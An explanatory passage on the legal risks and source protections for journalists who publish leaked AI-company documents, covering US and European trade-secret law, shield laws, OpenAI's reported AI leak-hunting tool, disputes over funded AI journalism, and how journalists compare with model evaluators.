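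Federal law prohibited people from disclosing a call if they had reason to know that someone had intercepted it illegally. The Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper anyway. He had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public issue. In its opinion (FindLaw), the majority reasoned that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it.

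The same reasoning would help the reporter with the Northfield memo, but the majority declined to decide whether it applied to trade secrets. Two of the six justices took a narrower view. Stephen Breyer, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, stressed that the call contained a threat to people's safety and that the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping it private. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, lists the talk of violence among the three main factors behind the decision.

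Breyer's opinion is still useful to the reporter because it cites legal authority that trade-secret law permits disclosures relevant to public health or safety. A warning that a model could kill hospital patients fits that description well, but the page explaining how to train the model does not.

#### *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*

A 2003 California Supreme Court decision would make publishing that page riskier. Andrew Bunner had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The association that licensed the encryption technology argued that the program revealed its trade secrets, which someone else had obtained improperly. A trial judge ordered Bunner to take it down.

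The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allowed such an order, assuming that the technology was still secret and that Bunner knew or should have known it had been improperly obtained. It considered the code highly technical and thought publishing it added nothing to public debate about DVD encryption. A lower court lifted the order the following year anyway, because so many people had already posted the program that the association probably no longer had a secret to protect.

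Other courts have given publishers more protection. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from posting Ford's internal documents, because banning speech before publication is almost always unconstitutional. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed all the claims, including those about trade secrets, in the Democratic National Committee's lawsuit against WikiLeaks over stolen documents. He wrote that a publisher may even ask for stolen documents if it takes no part in the theft.

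In a brief supporting two news websites against Apple, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005) argued that the First Amendment protects journalists who publish trade secrets without breaking the law to obtain them. The US Supreme Court has never settled the question. In the meantime, the reporter could publish the warning and choose to leave out the technical page, whereas Northfield might remove the same passage from an evaluator's report.

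#### Europe

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive deals with the problem more directly by requiring courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant obtained or disclosed the secret in exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media. Unlike the exception for revealing wrongdoing, this one can be used by a reporter even if Northfield broke no law.

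Judges still have to balance free expression against the company's rights, so a German newspaper couldn't assume that the exception covered the page on how ladder training works. The exception also applies only to trade-secret claims, so the reporter could still go to prison if he had broken into Northfield's offices.

In Britain, reporters can defend themselves against a claim for breach of confidence by showing that publication was in the public interest. But courts can also stop publication. When a source told William Goodwin, a trainee journalist, about a company's confidential business plan, British judges banned publication and fined him for refusing to name the source. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that ordering him to name the source violated his freedom of expression, partly because the ban already protected the company.

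### When the reporter signed something or helped to take the document

Reporters who sign a non-disclosure agreement give up much of their legal protection. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing over the broken promise. Northfield could make the same argument if a reporter signed an agreement to attend a confidential briefing and then wrote about the briefing.

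Judges sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that conceal crimes, and Breyer's opinion cites one such case. This might help a reporter who published evidence that Northfield had lied to regulators, but probably not one who published a warning about a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

The agreement might also affect documents the reporter gets elsewhere. Many agreements exclude information that the recipient lawfully obtains from someone else, but the exclusion often doesn't apply if that person owed the company a duty of secrecy. The engineer owed one, so the form the reporter signed at reception could prevent him from using her memo.

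*Bartnicki* doesn't protect people who obtain information unlawfully. Breyer noted that nobody had accused the broadcasters of ordering, encouraging or assisting the interception. If the reporter logged in to Northfield's network with the engineer's password, he could face criminal charges for the intrusion, however important the memo was.

California's courts have treated asking a source for documents as ordinary reporting, so it is relatively safe. The risk rises if the reporter tells the source which folder to copy or how to avoid detection, because a prosecutor could argue that the reporter was no longer just receiving information. The table gives rough estimates of these risks for a reporter in California.

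| How the reporter got the memo | Publishing the warning | Publishing the technical page |
|---|---|---|
| It arrived without his asking | Low risk | Moderate risk; a judge might order him to remove it |
| He asked the engineer for it | Fairly low risk | Moderate risk |
| Northfield showed it to him under a non-disclosure agreement | High risk of a contract claim | High risk of contract and trade-secret claims |
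| He copied it using the engineer's password | High risk because of the intrusion | High risk because of the intrusion and the trade secret |

Even a weak lawsuit can cost a small newsletter more than it can afford. Forty states and Washington, DC, have laws that penalise people who sue to suppress public debate, but Congress has not passed one, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* (2026). California's law lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss such a lawsuit early and make the company that sued pay the defendant's legal fees.

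### Protecting the source

A shield law protects journalists who refuse to name sources or hand over unpublished material. California's is part of the state constitution. Judges there can't hold journalists in contempt for refusing, so they can't fine or jail them for it.

The main case on leaked company secrets is the California Court of Appeal's *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). In November 2004, two websites published details of an unreleased Apple audio device, codenamed Asteroid. Apple sued the unknown leakers and got permission to subpoena the websites and a company that hosted one site's email.

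The appeal judges ruled against Apple on three grounds. A federal privacy law stopped the email company from handing over the messages. California's shield law protected the websites' unpublished information. The constitution also gave the journalists a qualified right to protect their sources, which Apple could not overcome because it hadn't exhausted other ways of finding the leaker.

Apple had argued that the websites were stealing trade secrets and weren't doing "legitimate" journalism. The judges refused to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate journalism and found that the websites gathered and published news much as a newspaper does. A newsletter about AI would probably be treated the same way. Someone who posted a Northfield memo in a public chatroom might not be, because the judges distinguished a news site from a casual visitor to a discussion forum.

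The decision protected the sources but didn't establish that the websites could lawfully publish Apple's secrets. Apple had not sued the websites, and the California Court of Appeal noted that publishing a company's confidential information "may expose them to liability". If Northfield sued the reporter himself, the judge still couldn't jail him for refusing to identify the engineer, but might penalise the refusal in other ways, such as by treating a disputed fact as proved.

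#### The lack of a general federal law

California's shield law might not help a journalist if Northfield sued under the federal trade-secret statute, because federal judges would apply federal rules on privilege. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, gives journalists some protection in civil cases, but judges weigh that protection against the other side's need for the information.

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate said its new bill would make Massachusetts the 42nd state to protect journalists' sources. It also acknowledged that a state law can't protect them from federal investigations or grand juries.

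The PRESS Act, a bill in Congress, would fill much of this gap by barring federal agencies and courts from forcing journalists, or the phone and internet companies they use, to reveal sources except in emergencies such as terrorism. The House passed it unanimously in 2024, but Donald Trump told Republicans to "kill this bill" and it stalled in the Senate, according to TRT World's *Why is Trump trying to scuttle proposed law to protect journalists?* In November 2026, supporters were still asking the next Congress to pass it.

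Recent leak investigations show why sources might worry. The FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home, which *In House testimony, RCFP highlights Trump administration's threats to press freedom* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) called unprecedented. In September, court proceedings revealed that the Justice Department wanted a journalist's LinkedIn records, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans value press freedom but differ on its limits*.

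Both investigations concerned national security, not company secrets. But the government has already used national security to justify restricting Anthropic's models. If an official leaked a classified report on an AI model, prosecutors could treat the case the same way, and the reporter might face legal risk under the Espionage Act as well as trade-secret law.

#### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

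A company doesn't need a subpoena to search its own records. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, its security team reportedly gives the text to the system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system finds files or channels containing the published information and identifies who had access to them.

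The evidence for this is limited. The Information attributed the claim to one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the system has ever caught anyone. The Decoder speculated that the system might be related to a data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers had described publicly. No public evidence shows that OpenAI used the system before it dismissed the three researchers in October.

Even if the report is accurate, the system could only suggest suspects. A hundred people might have opened a file that one of them leaked. The leaker could also be an employee who heard about the contents over lunch and never opened the file, in which case the search might point only to innocent colleagues.

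Companies made such comparisons long before ChatGPT. In the Asteroid case, Apple's investigators noticed that a drawing on one website looked identical to one in a confidential presentation, except that the website had added its address and the confidentiality label was missing. Some of the articles repeated the presentation almost word for word. AI could make these searches much faster and extend them to every message an employee has sent at work.

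The Northfield reporter can reduce the risk by paraphrasing the memo, leaving out details that only a few people know, and asking the engineer not to contact him from a work computer. However, paraphrasing makes his story harder for readers to check. Publishing the original memo would be more convincing but would give Northfield an exact text to search for.

### The dispute over funded AI journalism

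In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter.

The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. The NBC story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI and helps fund Tarbell. NBC later added a disclosure. Tarbell fellows have also worked at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and The Information. Semafor, which published Tani's story, briefly had a fellow too but ended the arrangement without publishing the fellow's work.

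Critics of the programme say newsrooms are accepting free labour from people who want a particular kind of coverage. A funder can influence coverage by choosing which subjects get an extra reporter, even if it never edits an article. Another Tarbell funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Tarbell says it never directs coverage and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. People at several host organisations said fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. Coefficient Giving also says it is not involved in coverage decisions. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor on the fellowship or its complaint.

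Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by a group with a point of view. NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, since the story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders. But OpenAI reportedly objected to the funding, not the facts, and a conflict of interest doesn't make a story false.

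Newsrooms have commercial conflicts of interest too. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licenses articles to OpenAI, while *The New York Times* is suing the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which criticised the company's new arrangements with evaluators, disclosed that the magazine's parent organisation had sued OpenAI. Readers could therefore take the lawsuit into account and check the article's claims against OpenAI's published terms.

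### Journalists and evaluators compared

| | Journalists | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Released models, and whatever people choose to show or give them | Anything from released models to near-employee access, depending on the agreement |
| Independence | Need no permission to investigate, but may want interviews; their employers and funders can have conflicts | Usually depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for credits or fees |
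| Freedom to publish | No company approval unless they agreed to it; some risk of a lawsuit | Whatever the contract allows |
| Protecting sources | Shield laws in most states, but no general federal one | No clear legal protection; the developer may choose whom they interview |

Evaluators can answer technical questions that most reporters can't, as METR and Redwood Research did with the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Even they had trouble with the volume of material. Mother Jones pointed out that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgment much worse than a human researcher's. A reporter who received the same files in a leak would have the same problem and probably less expertise.

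Journalists are freer than evaluators to decide what to investigate. OpenAI limited the questions and dates that METR's investigation covered, but it had no say in what *The New York Times* asked its sources, so the newspaper could report on earlier warnings to executives. For the new assessments, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones, whereas it can't choose which reporter a newspaper assigns to a story.

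Reporters and evaluators both depend to some extent on good terms with developers. A reporter who writes a harsh article may lose his next interview, but he can still call former employees or read court files. An evaluator that loses its access may be able to evaluate only the public product. Funding also matters. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly but is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Those nonprofits may face the same questions about their donors that Tarbell did.

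Evaluators also find it harder than journalists to protect sources. Because OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may speak to, the company will usually know who could have told Apollo something. An evaluator might argue that its regular reports make it a periodical under California's shield law, but no court is known to have ruled on that. If the Northfield engineer wants someone to understand ladder training, her best chance is probably to be on the evaluator's interview list. If she needs to stay anonymous, she is better off with the reporter, provided she doesn't write to him from her work account.
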